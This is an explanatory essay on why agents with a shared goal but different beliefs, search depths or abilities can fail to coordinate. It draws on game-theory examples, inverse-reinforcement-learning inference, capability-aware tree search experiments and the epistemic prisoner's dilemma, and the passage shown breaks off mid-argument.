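# Can agents with the same goal but different abilities coordinate when each thinks the other's plan is irrational?

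## What it means to share a goal and misread a partner

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program, a robot or a person. Two agents can want the same outcome and still work against each other. If one plans further ahead, has better information or can do things the other cannot, its plan may look like a mistake to its partner. The partner may then try to correct the mistake, or may conclude that they never shared a goal. Gold and Colman (2018) observe in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that most of the literature on cooperation concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. In the situations considered here, coordination fails even though neither agent gains by betraying the other.

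### Common payoffs and separate beliefs

The standard model of agents with one goal is the common-payoff game. A game in this sense consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a textbook, call a game common-payoff if, for every combination of actions *a* and every pair of players *i* and *j*,

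u_i(a) = u_j(a).

In their example, two drivers head towards each other in a country without traffic rules. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Neither driver wants anything at the other's expense, so they only need to choose the same side.

That definition attaches the numbers directly to actions. But an action can lead to several outcomes, so an agent has to weigh them by probability. The agent's expected utility for an action is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. The utilities represent what the agent wants and the probabilities represent what it believes, so two agents can have the same utilities but mostly different probabilities.

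Suppose two couriers both want a parcel delivered. Both value an on-time delivery at 10, a late one at 6 and a lost parcel at 0. The coast road is always late, so it is worth 6 to both. The mountain road is on time if the pass is open, but the parcel is lost if the pass is closed. One courier puts the chance of an open pass at 0.9, so the mountain road is worth 9 to her. Her colleague puts it at 0.3, so the same road is worth 3 to him. Each thinks the other's route is plainly wrong, even though they agree about the value of every outcome. Agents who share a goal have the same utilities, but they act on expected utilities, which also depend on how likely they think each outcome is.

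The couriers have different world models, meaning different beliefs about what each action will lead to. Two doctors who want the same patient to recover differ in the same way if they suspect different diseases. A world model is one part of an agent's capability, which is what it can work out, know or do. Another part is search depth, the number of moves ahead a planner looks before choosing. A chess program that searches two moves ahead will reject a sacrifice that brings an advantage only on the fifth. Agents also differ in skill, as strong and weak chess players do, and in the actions available to them, since a robot that can lift a crate can follow plans that a child cannot. Any of these differences can make an action look good to one agent and bad to its partner, even when both have the same utilities.

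### Equals can fail too

It would be tidy if inequality explained all the failures. It doesn't, and the smallest counterexample is a game called Hi-Lo. Both players get the number in the cell:

| | Partner plays High | Partner plays Low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High** | 2 | 0 |
| **Low** | 0 | 1 |

*Rational Coordination Without Beliefs* (Colombo and Guala, 2021) illustrates the problem with two parents, Ann and Bob. After work, one must fetch the children from the nursery and the other must shop for dinner. Ann's office is nearer the superstore and Bob's is nearer the nursery, so it is obviously best for Ann to shop and Bob to fetch the children (High). The reverse also works but takes more driving (Low). If both go to the same place, either the children or the dinner must wait. They haven't agreed who will do what, and Ann has left her phone at the office.

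Almost everybody thinks Ann should go shopping, but it is hard to say why. The usual rule of rational choice in games is to play a best response, which is the best plan given what one believes the other player will do. If Ann thinks Bob will play High with probability *p*, High is worth 2*p* to her and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so she should play High if *p* is more than 1/3. But *p* ought to depend on what Bob expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. Gold and Colman call this a vicious circle. High–High and Low–Low are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player would want to switch alone, and the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other.

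Several attempts to show that Ann and Bob should play High fail. Suppose Ann has no idea what Bob will do, so she gives each of his options a probability of ½. Her argument for High then undermines its own assumption. High has an expected payoff of 1 for her and Low only ½, but if this reasoning were sound, Bob could use it to predict that Ann will play High. He would then play High for certain, which contradicts her assumption that he is equally likely to play either. Altruism doesn't help either, because the two players' payoffs are already equal, so a player who mixes them in any proportion ends up with the same table.

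Gold and Colman's answer is team reasoning, in which a player asks what the pair wants and then does her part in it. High–High is uniquely best for the pair, so she plays High. Colombo and Guala object that reasoning as a team benefits a player only if her partner does so too, which creates a second coordination problem. They propose "belief-less reasoning", in which each player ignores what the other believes, looks for the combination that best serves both their goals, and does her share of it. The philosophical dispute is still open, but in experiments virtually all players choose High.

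These solutions assume that both players read the same table, which is a problem for agents of unequal ability. Suppose Ann suspects that Bob has confused the distances, so she thinks the probability that he will go to the nursery is less than 1/3. Her best response is then to go there herself. If Bob had the distances right, they both go to the nursery and nobody buys dinner. Ann's doubt about Bob caused the mismatch she was trying to avoid, even though Bob made no mistake.

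People who share a goal can fail to coordinate when they have to reason about what a partner knows. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) reports an experiment in which two colleagues with identical interests arrive at work at slightly different times and must each choose, without talking, between the canteen and the office. Meeting in the canteen before 9:00 pays best, and meeting in the office pays almost as well. Choosing different places is expensive, and so is going to the canteen at 9:00 or later. A player who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but her colleague may arrive at 9:00, too late for it. A player who arrives at 8:40 must consider that a colleague arriving at 8:50 would have this worry, and the same reasoning extends to earlier arrivals. Players began with $10 and would have kept $9.80 after ten rounds if both had always chosen the office, but they ended up with significantly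 less.

Agents with a shared goal also have to find the best joint plan. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* points out that a game with common payoffs always has one, a joint strategy that gives every player at least as much as any other joint strategy would. The paper's main result is that deciding whether some joint strategy reaches a given expected payoff is NP-complete, even in very simple games where chance moves once and then each player moves once. No known method for solving this problem stays fast as the games grow. Real agents therefore settle for approximations, and agents with different computing power may well settle for different ones.

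### Alignment does not supply capability

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures whether agents want the same thing separately from how well they can achieve it. In a delegation game, people (the principals) hand their decisions to machines (the agents), which interact on their behalf. Alignment is the similarity of preferences, both between each agent and its own principal and among the agents. Capability is measured at two levels. An agent's individual capability is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the attainable utility that the agent forgoes, given what the others are doing. Collective capability is how far the agents move, by whatever means, from their worst equilibrium towards the best achievable outcome.

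Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of these four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so perfect alignment implies nothing about capability. What it does guarantee is that there is nothing to bargain over, because the best joint outcome is also the best outcome for each agent. They then bound how much the principals can lose. With alignment perfect throughout, the bound shrinks (up to a scaling factor) to

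(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀).

Here w* is the best achievable average payoff, w₀ is the payoff in the worst equilibrium of faultless players, w_ε is the worst payoff once players make errors of size ε, and CC is collective capability. The left-hand term is the loss from individual mistakes. The right-hand term is the loss from failures to coordinate, which can be positive even if nobody makes a mistake. For example, two faultless Hi-Lo players stuck on Low lose 1 each, and that whole loss falls under the right-hand term.

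The mistakes term can be much larger than the mistakes. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any error size, however small, there is a game in which faultless players reach the best possible outcome and players with errors of that size can end up arbitrarily close to the worst. A common-payoff game with this character is easy to build:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
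| **A** | 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **B** | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| **C** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A is the best action whatever the partner does, and two players who both choose A collect 100. If both play B instead, they collect 0.99. Against a partner who plays B, the best reply earns 1 and the worst earns 0, so each player has an individual capability of 0.99, even though together they collect less than a hundredth of what they could have had. Each has little reason to regret its own choice, because switching to A while the partner still played B would gain only 0.01.

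This is a worst case, and in many games errors do far less harm. When Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes, alignment affected the principals' welfare more than capability did, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The theorem shows that a shared goal is not always enough, but it does not show that small errors are usually ruinous.

They also tried to estimate the four measures from data and found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. To judge capability, an observer has to compare what agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and data from agents whose ability never changes may not allow that comparison. They estimated alignment from recorded payoffs, but an agent watching its partner usually sees only moves, so it has to infer the partner's goal and ability from the same evidence.

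### Three readings of a surprising move

When a partner makes a move that the observer would have rejected, the partner may have made a mistake, it may have a different goal, or it may know or see something that the observer does not, which makes the move a good one. The observer should correct a mistake, stop relying on a partner with a different goal, and not interfere with a good move it doesn't understand.

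To choose between these readings, an observer needs some account of how goals produce actions. A common choice is the noisily rational model (also called Boltzmann-rational), which assumes that an agent picks better actions more often, but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a).

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses well, from picking at random at β = 0 to almost always picking the best action as β grows. Researchers use the model in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. When one agent applies the model to another, the "value" in the formula is normally the value as the observer estimates it, which can lead the observer to misread a partner whose abilities differ from its own.

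Say the observer values a direct route at 10 and a detour at 6, with β = 1. A partner with the same goal and the same view of the world would take the detour with probability e⁶/(e¹⁰ + e⁶), or about 0.018. The observer starts out trusting, with 0.95 on "same goal, same view" and 0.05 on "other goal", where a partner with another goal takes either route half the time. The partner takes the detour. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a shared goal is

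(0.95 × 0.018) / (0.95 × 0.018 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.41.

Before the partner's two odd choices, the agent was nearly certain that they shared a goal. After the second, it puts the probability at 0.02.

Suppose the observer also considers a hypothesis called "same goal, sees further". Its prior of 0.10 is taken from "same goal, same view", so the total prior on a shared goal is still 0.95. A partner who sees further takes the detour 98 per cent of the time. The observer's probability of a shared goal falls to 0.82 after one detour, then rises to 0.89 after a second.

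| Observer's belief in a shared goal | Before | After 1 detour | After 2 | After 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same view or other goal, β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| Same view or other goal, β = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| With "sees further" added, β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Both observers with β = 1 did the arithmetic correctly on the same evidence. The distrust came entirely from a missing hypothesis.

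The middle row tests the simple fix of lowering β so that the observer expects more slips. This observer forgives the first detour exactly as much as one who allows for a better-informed partner, though the match is a coincidence. Their judgments diverge with each further detour because the noisily rational model treats every slip as an independent accident, which soon makes a run of identical slips very improbable. But a better-informed partner will depart from the observer's plan in the same way whenever the same situation comes up. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the same warning about human biases, that repeated suboptimal actions distort an inference that assumes noisy rationality.

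The recovery in the bottom row depends on the assumption that a partner with another goal would pick its route at random. If the other goal also favours the detour, 98 per cent of the time, belief in a shared goal falls to 0.70 after one detour and 0.67 after two, then stays there. "Sees further" and "other goal" now predict the same moves, so the observer keeps the two-to-one odds it held between them at the start.

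### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this impasse is general. They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which is what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's rationality and bias. An observer sees the behaviour π and tries to infer both. For every behaviour and every reward function, some planner satisfies p(R) = π, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it is given. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Watching more games would not settle which, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

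Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of these explanations does not rule out the silly ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and some of the silliest explanations are among the simplest by this measure. In one, the agent wants nothing and just happens to behave as it does. In another, the agent's only desire at each moment is to do whatever it is doing. And for any sensible pair of planner and reward, there is an equally simple pair with both signs flipped, in which the agent wants the opposite and pursues it exactly backwards.

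People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. Partners with very different abilities may lack these shared assumptions.

Sometimes there is evidence of an agent's goal beyond its behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning hand. These opposite goals, combined with different ways of estimating the odds, lead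 to the same call. If Alice were a program, anyone who read her code could see whether she estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's confidence, provided the variables mean what their names suggest.

The theorem is about an observer who knows neither the goal nor the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that modest assumptions about the two would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. A shared goal is a strong assumption of this kind. If one designer gave two programs the same reward function and both can verify it, each starts with zero probability that the other has a different goal, and no number of detours will raise it. A partner's bare statement that it shares the goal is weaker evidence because a partner with another goal might say the same. The harder the statement would be for such a partner to make, the more credible it is. If a partner with another goal would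 make the claim half the time and one with the same goal would always make it, hearing it only doubles the odds of a shared goal, which raises a probability of 0.02 to about 0.04.

Because the observer in the example knows that its partner shares its goal, it can explain the detours only as noise or as better sight. Its belief that the partner sees further rises to 0.87 after one detour and above 0.99 after two. But these explanations omit a partner who shares the goal but sees less, and wrongly believes that the direct route is closed. Such a partner would take the detour just as reliably, so the detours wouldn't change the observer's initial odds between seeing further and seeing less. The observer can rule out bad faith because it knows the goal, but it can't tell which of the two agents is wrong about the route. To find out, it needs evidence other than the partner's choices, such as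 how the detours turned out or a reason for them that it can check.

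## Two planners that look different distances ahead

The couriers disagreed because they had different beliefs about a mountain pass. Two agents with identical beliefs about how the world works can disagree just as badly if one looks further ahead than the other. *Toward Capability-Aware Cooperation for Decentralized Planning* (Jin, Hong and Rinard, IROS robotics workshop on *Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2022) isolates this case. Its agents are two programs that receive the same reward, know each other's goal, know exactly what every action does and see every move. They differ only in how far ahead they search. An "expert" looks 20 or 30 moves ahead, and a "novice" looks 2 or 10. On two small tasks, an expert paired with a novice scored worse than two novices.

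### How the planners search

A planner can represent the future as a tree. The root is the present position, and each branch is a move that leads to a new position. The value of a move is the total reward along the best path that starts with it. With four moves available at every step, there are 16 paths of two moves and about 1.1 trillion paths of twenty moves, so a planner that looks twenty moves ahead can't examine every path.

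Monte Carlo tree search deals with this by sampling. Its inventors published it in 2006 as a way to play the board game Go. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the method, credits it with raising Go programs from average amateur to advanced amateur level. The program repeats four steps. It moves down the part of the tree it has already built, choosing a branch at each position. At the edge, it adds the positions that come next. From there, it plays random moves and adds up the rewards. Then it uses the result to update the average for each move along the path.

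When it chooses a branch, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. A common rule picks the move with the highest

average result + c√(ln N / n),

where n is how often the program has tried the move, N is how often it has visited the position, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c = 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. A move with an average of 0.6 over 90 trials gets 0.83, and a move with an average of 0.5 over 10 trials gets 1.18, so the second gets the next trial. The program can stop after any number of rounds and play whichever move looks best so far.

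Jin and colleagues limit how deep each program may search, so rewards beyond that limit don't affect its choice. Each program also has to predict its partner, which makes half the moves in the search tree. An ordinary planner assumes that its partner will choose whatever the planner itself rates highest. This works only if both arrive at the same ratings, which receiving the same reward doesn't guarantee.

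### Wall of Fire

In the first task, Wall of Fire, the two players take turns moving a single avatar on a grid, for 20 turns in all. The grid has neutral tiles on the left, then a band of fire, then coins. The players lose 2 points for every turn that ends on fire and gain 100 for each coin, which they can collect only once. The expert looks 20 moves ahead and the novice looks 2.

The best play is to walk straight through the fire. The five steps in it lose 10 points, and the remaining fifteen turns bring in fifteen coins, for a score of 1490. Two experts do this. Two novices never enter the fire and score 0, because the first coin is six moves away and a planner that looks two moves ahead foresees only a loss of 4 points.

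When an expert plays with a novice, the expert moves the avatar onto the first burning tile. On the novice's turn, two more steps forward would lose 4 points and two steps back would lose none, so the novice moves back. The expert still sees 1490 points available and steps into the fire again. If this goes on for the whole game, the expert enters the fire ten times and the pair scores −20, which is the score Jin and colleagues report.

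The novice would need to look only five moves ahead to follow the plan after the expert's first step. It would then see the four remaining burning tiles and the coin, together worth 92 points, and walk on. It would never have entered the fire by itself, because from outside it would see only five burning tiles. So a partner can follow a plan it could not have found, provided the first steps bring the reward within its view.

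Jin and colleagues say that differences in search depth can lead to arbitrarily poor outcomes. For example, if the penalty for each burning tile were 200 points instead of 2, two experts would still cross and finish with 500, but an expert and a novice who kept undoing each other's moves would lose 2000.

### Narrow Tunnel

In the second task, Narrow Tunnel, each player controls its own avatar and may also stand still. A red coin is worth 30 if the red avatar collects it, and a blue coin is worth 1 if the blue avatar collects it. Either avatar destroys the other's coins by picking them up. The expert looks 30 moves ahead and the novice looks 10.

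The avatars block each other in the tunnel, so one has to let the other through. Two experts send red first and score 90. The blue avatar starts six steps from its coins and the red avatar eight, which Jin and colleagues say is too far for a novice to reach. Two novices therefore send blue first and score 4.

When the expert plays red and the novice plays blue, the avatars meet in the middle and stay there, and the pair scores 0. Only the blue coins matter in the novice's search, so the best joint plan it finds is for red to back out. In the expert's search, the red coins are worth far more, so the best joint plan is for blue to back out. Each program expects its partner to follow the plan that the program itself found, so it stands still and waits for the partner to move. An ordinary planner learns nothing when the partner doesn't move, and makes the same prediction on the next turn.

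| Team | Wall of Fire | Narrow Tunnel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two novices | 0 | 4 |
| Two experts | 1490 | 90 |
| Expert and novice | −20 | 0 |
| Expert that estimates its partner's depth, and novice | −2 | 4 |

### A stronger partner can lower the score

In both tasks, a team of one expert and one novice does worse than a team of two novices, while a team of two experts does much better. The expert is the better planner on any test of individual ability. Its extra depth hurts the mixed team because its plans need a partner that continues them, and it assumes the novice will.

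The same thing can happen when agents differ in how deeply they reason about each other. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had agents built on a language model play 15 rounds of a game with two options. Each round, both agents earn 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. They start on the same option, and each can see the other's previous choice.

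The simplest agent expects its partner to repeat its last choice, so it switches. A more sophisticated agent expects the partner to switch, so it stays. Together these two score 75, the maximum. A still more sophisticated agent expects its partner to have worked this out and to stay, so it switches. The simplest agent also switches, so when these two are paired, the extra layer of reasoning lowers the score from 75 to 0.

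Mistakes in that game lower the score unusually sharply because each choice has only one good reply. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's answers more random, the same replacement lowered the score only from 73.5 to 64.2. Extra reasoning can also help. In the original game, a pair of the simplest agents scores 0, but the pair scores 75 if one of them is made one step more sophisticated.

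### Estimating how far the partner sees

The remedy that Jin and colleagues propose is to let the expert consider that its partner may see less far. They call the method capability-aware Monte Carlo tree search. The expert keeps a probability p(d) for each search depth d that its partner might have. Adding these up gives the probability that the partner sees at least d moves ahead:

P(d) = p(d) + p(d + 1) + p(d + 2) + …

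When the expert's search finds a reward r at depth d, the expert counts it as P(d) × r, where P(d) is the chance that the partner sees that far. If that chance is one in ten, a coin worth 100 counts as 10. The expert discounts penalties the same way. It therefore avoids plans whose benefits the partner probably can't see.

The expert at first assumes that its partner looks as far ahead as it does, so it plays its first turn at full strength. After each of the partner's moves, it works out which search depths would have made that move the best choice. It can check every depth up to its own in a single pass through the tree it has already built. Each observed move adds one count, split equally among the depths that fit, and the probability of each depth is its share of the total count.

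Sometimes the partner makes a move that isn't the best one at any depth the observer can check. Jin and colleagues assume that every player chooses the best move at some depth, so they infer from such a move that the partner looks further ahead than the observer. They then assign the whole count to the observer's own maximum depth.

In Wall of Fire, stepping back off the first burning tile is best for a planner that looks one to four moves ahead, and wrong for one that looks five or more. The expert therefore adds a quarter of a count to each of those four depths. Its next move depends on α, the count it initially placed on its own depth. With α = 1, the expert would now give a probability of ½ to depth 20 and ⅛ to each of the four shallow depths. Each coin would count as 50 points and crossing the fire would still be worth about 742, so the expert would go straight back in.

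In the reported runs it didn't. The expert paid the penalty once, stayed on the neutral tiles with the novice and finished on −2. Jin and colleagues don't report their α, but if the search were exact and later rewards counted in full, α would have to be below about 0.003 for the expert to give up so quickly. With α that low, the partner's first move almost erases the starting assumption. This does no harm when the partner is a program that always plays at one depth, but a capable partner that made a mistake on its first move would look like a novice until its later moves corrected the impression.

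### What the expert gives up

In Narrow Tunnel, the expert lets the blue avatar through after one turn of deadlock, and the pair scores 4. With this method, the expert ends the conflict by giving up the better plan. Both scores are better than the ordinary expert's but far below what two experts achieve.

With a novice that never changes, the most the expert could earn in Wall of Fire was 0, because a step back would cancel every step forward. The expert lost 2 points learning this. The other 1490 points were available only if the novice played differently, and the method gives the novice no reason to do so.

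Jin and colleagues prove that searching with these reduced rewards is equivalent to searching a tree averaged over the partner's possible search depths. The best move in that tree is not necessarily the best response to the partner, however. The expert discounts a distant reward because the partner can't see it, even if the expert could collect it alone.

The evidence comes from two tasks designed to bring out the problem. Each was tested with one pair of planning depths, and the scores are medians of five runs. This is enough to establish that the failure can happen between perfectly aligned planners, but not to estimate how common it is or how large it would be in a task that wasn't designed to produce it.

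### A test in checkers

A follow-up study by Jin, Hong and colleagues (2023), *Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It used a version of checkers in which an expert and a novice on the same side take turns to move. The expert now predicts which move a partner of each planning depth would choose and plans around that, instead of shrinking distant rewards as before.

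Teams whose expert estimated its partner's depth played 960 games against teams whose expert did not, and their wins exceeded their losses by 3.3 per cent of the games played. If no games were drawn, chance alone would typically shift that figure by about three percentage points, so this is weak evidence that estimating the partner's depth helps.

A second set of games, against a single opponent, was more informative. The figures are again wins minus losses, as a percentage of 600 games:

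| Expert's approach to its novice partner | Opponent as weak as the novice | Opponent as strong as the expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes an equal | 12.8 | −17.7 |
| Estimates the depth | 26.0 | −21.2 |
| Knows the true depth | 25.3 | −14.5 |

Against weak opponents, estimating the partner's depth clearly helped. Against strong ones, it seems to have been slightly worse than not estimating it, although the gap is small enough to be chance. Jin and colleagues attribute this to wrong estimates early in the game, before the expert had seen enough of its partner's moves. A strong opponent leaves less time to recover from such errors. The expert that knew the true depth from the start did better, which fits their explanation.

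People can make this kind of estimate too. Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied a game where two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a pile of nine, and whoever takes the last item loses. The second player can always win with correct play. But winning paid 500 units for the first player and 200 for the second, while losing paid 50, so moving first was a good gamble if the opponent was more than one-third likely to make a mistake. Experienced players took that gamble more often when they learned that their opponent had lost a similar game to a computer. Rampal also found that mistakes became rarer as the pile shrank, as one would expect if people can see only a few moves ahead.

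Those players were rivals, and they used what they had learned to exploit a weaker opponent. An expert with a shared goal would use the same information to choose plans that its partner can follow. It might also need to know more than its partner's search depth. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) presents a more recent method that infers several hidden capabilities at once from a team's past behavior.

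### If the novice deferred

Only the expert adapts in Wall of Fire and Narrow Tunnel, but the novice also has evidence about its partner. The expert's step into the fire is not the best move at either depth the novice can check, so a novice using the same method would conclude that its partner looks further ahead.

Under the rule as Jin and colleagues wrote it, this conclusion would not change the novice's behavior. The count goes to the novice's own maximum depth, which is 2, so the novice still plans two moves ahead and still steps back. The 2023 method has the same gap, because a player that faces a stronger partner treats it as an equal. To benefit from what it has noticed, the novice would also need a rule for deferring to a stronger partner.

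Suppose the novice's rule were to continue in the same direction whenever its partner makes a move that fits no depth the novice can check. Jin and colleagues did not test this rule, but it would probably work in Wall of Fire. The expert steps onto the first burning tile, the novice continues to the second, and the expert moves to the third. From there, two steps forward and two steps back both cost 4, so the novice's own two-move search no longer gives it a reason to retreat. If it goes forward, the expert takes the fifth tile, the novice collects the first coin, and the pair finishes with 1490.

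Narrow Tunnel would be harder. The expert's avatar is standing still, so there is no direction to continue in. The novice might work out that its partner has seen something, but it would still have to guess that this means it has to back out of the tunnel.

Both players may also give way at once. If the expert and the novice each yield after one turn of deadlock, both will back out and might then both go back in. Mu and colleagues saw this kind of failure in their two-option game with an agent that works out how its partner reasons and adjusts to it. The agent scored at least 70 of the 75 points with every partner whose way of reasoning stayed fixed, but two copies of it scored 0 together because each kept adjusting to what the other had just stopped doing. A version that chose partly at random among its guesses scored about 68 with a copy of itself.

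In checkers, Jin and colleagues had both partners estimate each other's depth. Teams did somewhat better when each player took into account that its partner was also adapting than when each assumed its partner was not. They scored 27.0 compared with 21.0 when facing a weak opponent, and −19.7 compared with −21.8 when facing a strong one.

A more basic weakness of deference is that the novice can't check whether it is justified. An expert that suspects its partner of seeing less far ahead can run a shallower search and compare the result with the partner's move, but a novice can't search deeper than its own limit. If a faulty partner moved into the fire by mistake, that move would also match no search depth the novice could run, and the novice would follow. It would not see a coin until the avatar reached the fourth burning tile, and by then the pair would have lost 8 points.

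## Two doctors who disagree about the disease

The expert in Wall of Fire sees further than its partner. In most disagreements it is less clear who the expert is, and both sides may claim to be. *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* (MBlume, 2009) describes two doctors in a village with an epidemic. Both want to save the same patients, and neither has any medicine. One is more than 99 per cent sure that the disease is malaria, while the other is just as sure that it is bird flu.

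A third doctor, House, knows which disease it is, and both doctors trust him completely. He will tell them only after they have each chosen a medicine in separate rooms. The malaria doctor can choose 5,000 units of malaria medicine or 10,000 units of bird flu medicine. Her colleague can choose 5,000 units of bird flu medicine or 10,000 units of malaria medicine. So each can get twice as much of the medicine they think is useless.

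### A prisoner's dilemma without selfishness

Taking the medicine one believes in counts as defecting, and taking the other counts as cooperating. If the malaria doctor puts the chance of malaria at 0.99, she expects this many useful units:

| | He cooperates (10,000 malaria) | He defects (5,000 bird flu) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She cooperates (10,000 bird flu)** | 10,000 | 150 |
| **She defects (5,000 malaria)** | 14,850 | 5,000 |

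If she defects alone, the village gets 15,000 units of malaria medicine, which she values at 0.99 × 15,000. If she cooperates alone, it gets 15,000 units of bird flu medicine, which she values at 0.01 × 15,000. If both doctors cooperate or both defect, the village gets equal amounts of the two medicines, so the diagnosis doesn't matter.

She ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the same ordering for the ordinary game. Whatever her colleague does, defecting gains her 0.99 × 5,000 − 0.01 × 10,000 = 4,850 units. He reasons the same way with the diseases reversed, so both defect, and the village gets 5,000 useful units instead of 10,000.

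As with the couriers, the doctors' conflict comes entirely from their different probabilities. There is a general proof that agents with the same rewards but different world models can have any conflict that agents with different interests can have.

MBlume thinks the doctors should do better than 10,000 useful units. They should share their evidence, settle on one probability, and take 15,000 units of a single medicine if the odds for one disease exceed 2:1. If both accept a probability *p* of malaria, taking only malaria medicine yields an expected 15,000*p* useful units, while splitting yields 10,000 for certain. Taking only malaria medicine is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3, which is the same as odds above 2:1.

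The same threshold applies to what each doctor does alone, since 5,000*p* exceeds 10,000(1 − *p*) when *p* is above 2/3. The doctors therefore don't have to be nearly certain for the dilemma to arise. If each is only 70 per cent sure, defecting alone is worth 10,500 and mutual cooperation 10,000, and both still defect and end up with 5,000.

The dilemma requires a large village because, as a commenter on MBlume's post points out, extra medicine is useless once everyone has a dose. With 8,000 patients and one unit for each, mutual cooperation cures all of them, while a doctor who defects alone has only a 99 per cent chance of doing so. Each doctor would then want to cooperate if the other did, but would still defect if they expected the other to defect.

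The same structure appears outside medicine. Zollman (2019), in *The theory of games as a tool for the social epistemologist*, imagines two friends who disagree about whether a novelist will finish a series. The first assigns a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.75. Each cares only about accuracy, and cares about the other's accuracy as much as her own. Error is the squared distance from the truth. The first friend expects a combined error of 0.60 if neither moves, 0.39 if both move to the average of 0.425, 0.29 if only the second friend moves there, and 0.71 if only she does. As in the medical case, each would prefer that only the other move.

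### What Aumann's theorem requires

MBlume says that at least one of the doctors must be failing at rationality. This claim rests on a theorem about priors and posteriors, the probabilities a person holds before and after seeing some evidence. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their posteriors for an event, those posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

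The proof starts with every body of evidence that the malaria doctor might have, given what is common knowledge. Her posterior is itself common knowledge, so it must be the same number, q₁, whichever evidence she has. The probability of malaria given only the common knowledge is an average of these posteriors, so it is also q₁. The same argument for her colleague gives q₂ for that probability. The doctors started from one prior and have the same common knowledge, so q₁ = q₂.

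Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once. The first sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the second sees tails and gives it a 1/3 chance. When they hear each other's numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working this out is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other made. A person who saw three heads and one tail would also say 2/3, so the number doesn't show how many tosses it is based on. Aumann's theorem implies that they will still converge if they keep announcing revised numbers.

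Critics have mostly objected to the assumption of a common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) calls it a very strong assumption for people and AI systems, and unlikely to hold even between two people. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) defends it by asking what grounds anyone has for favouring their own prior, when for all they know it was switched with someone else's at birth.

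When abilities differ, though, I expect the trouble to start with how people apply Bayes' rule. Aumann remarks that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of errors in calculating posteriors, by which he means systematic biases, not slips of arithmetic. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows that Aumann's proof relies on an unstated assumption of common knowledge that both people update correctly. Without that common knowledge, two people who share a prior can go on disagreeing even if neither ever makes a mistake.

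Disagreement can also persist when two agents know they share a prior, but one isn't sure the other knows it. In one of Lederman's examples, there are six possible states, numbered 1 to 6. Evens learns which pair the true state is in (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6), and Odds learns whether it is in the lower half (1–3) or the upper half (4–6). Evens always gives an even number a probability of 1/2, and Odds always gives it 1/3, so they learn nothing from hearing each other's probabilities and continue to disagree. Odds would have had a different prior if the state had been in the upper half. The true state is 1, so they have the same prior and both know it. But Odds can't rule out state 3, in which Evens would have considered state 4 possible. Odds therefore isn't sure that Evens knows they share a prior.

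### How much distrust it takes

Another commenter on MBlume's post shows how both doctors could be blameless. Each has run sensible tests that leave them 99.5 per cent confident in their own diagnosis, one of them through bad luck. Each also has equally strong but misleading evidence that the other is incompetent. In the commenter's example, a competent doctor would report bird flu in 99 per cent of bird flu outbreaks and 0.1 per cent of malaria outbreaks, while an incompetent one would report it in 10 per cent of either. So the malaria doctor is right to stay about 99.5 per cent confident after hearing her colleague's diagnosis.

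Nearly all of that confidence depends on her low opinion of him, which is easy to check by changing it and keeping the other figures:

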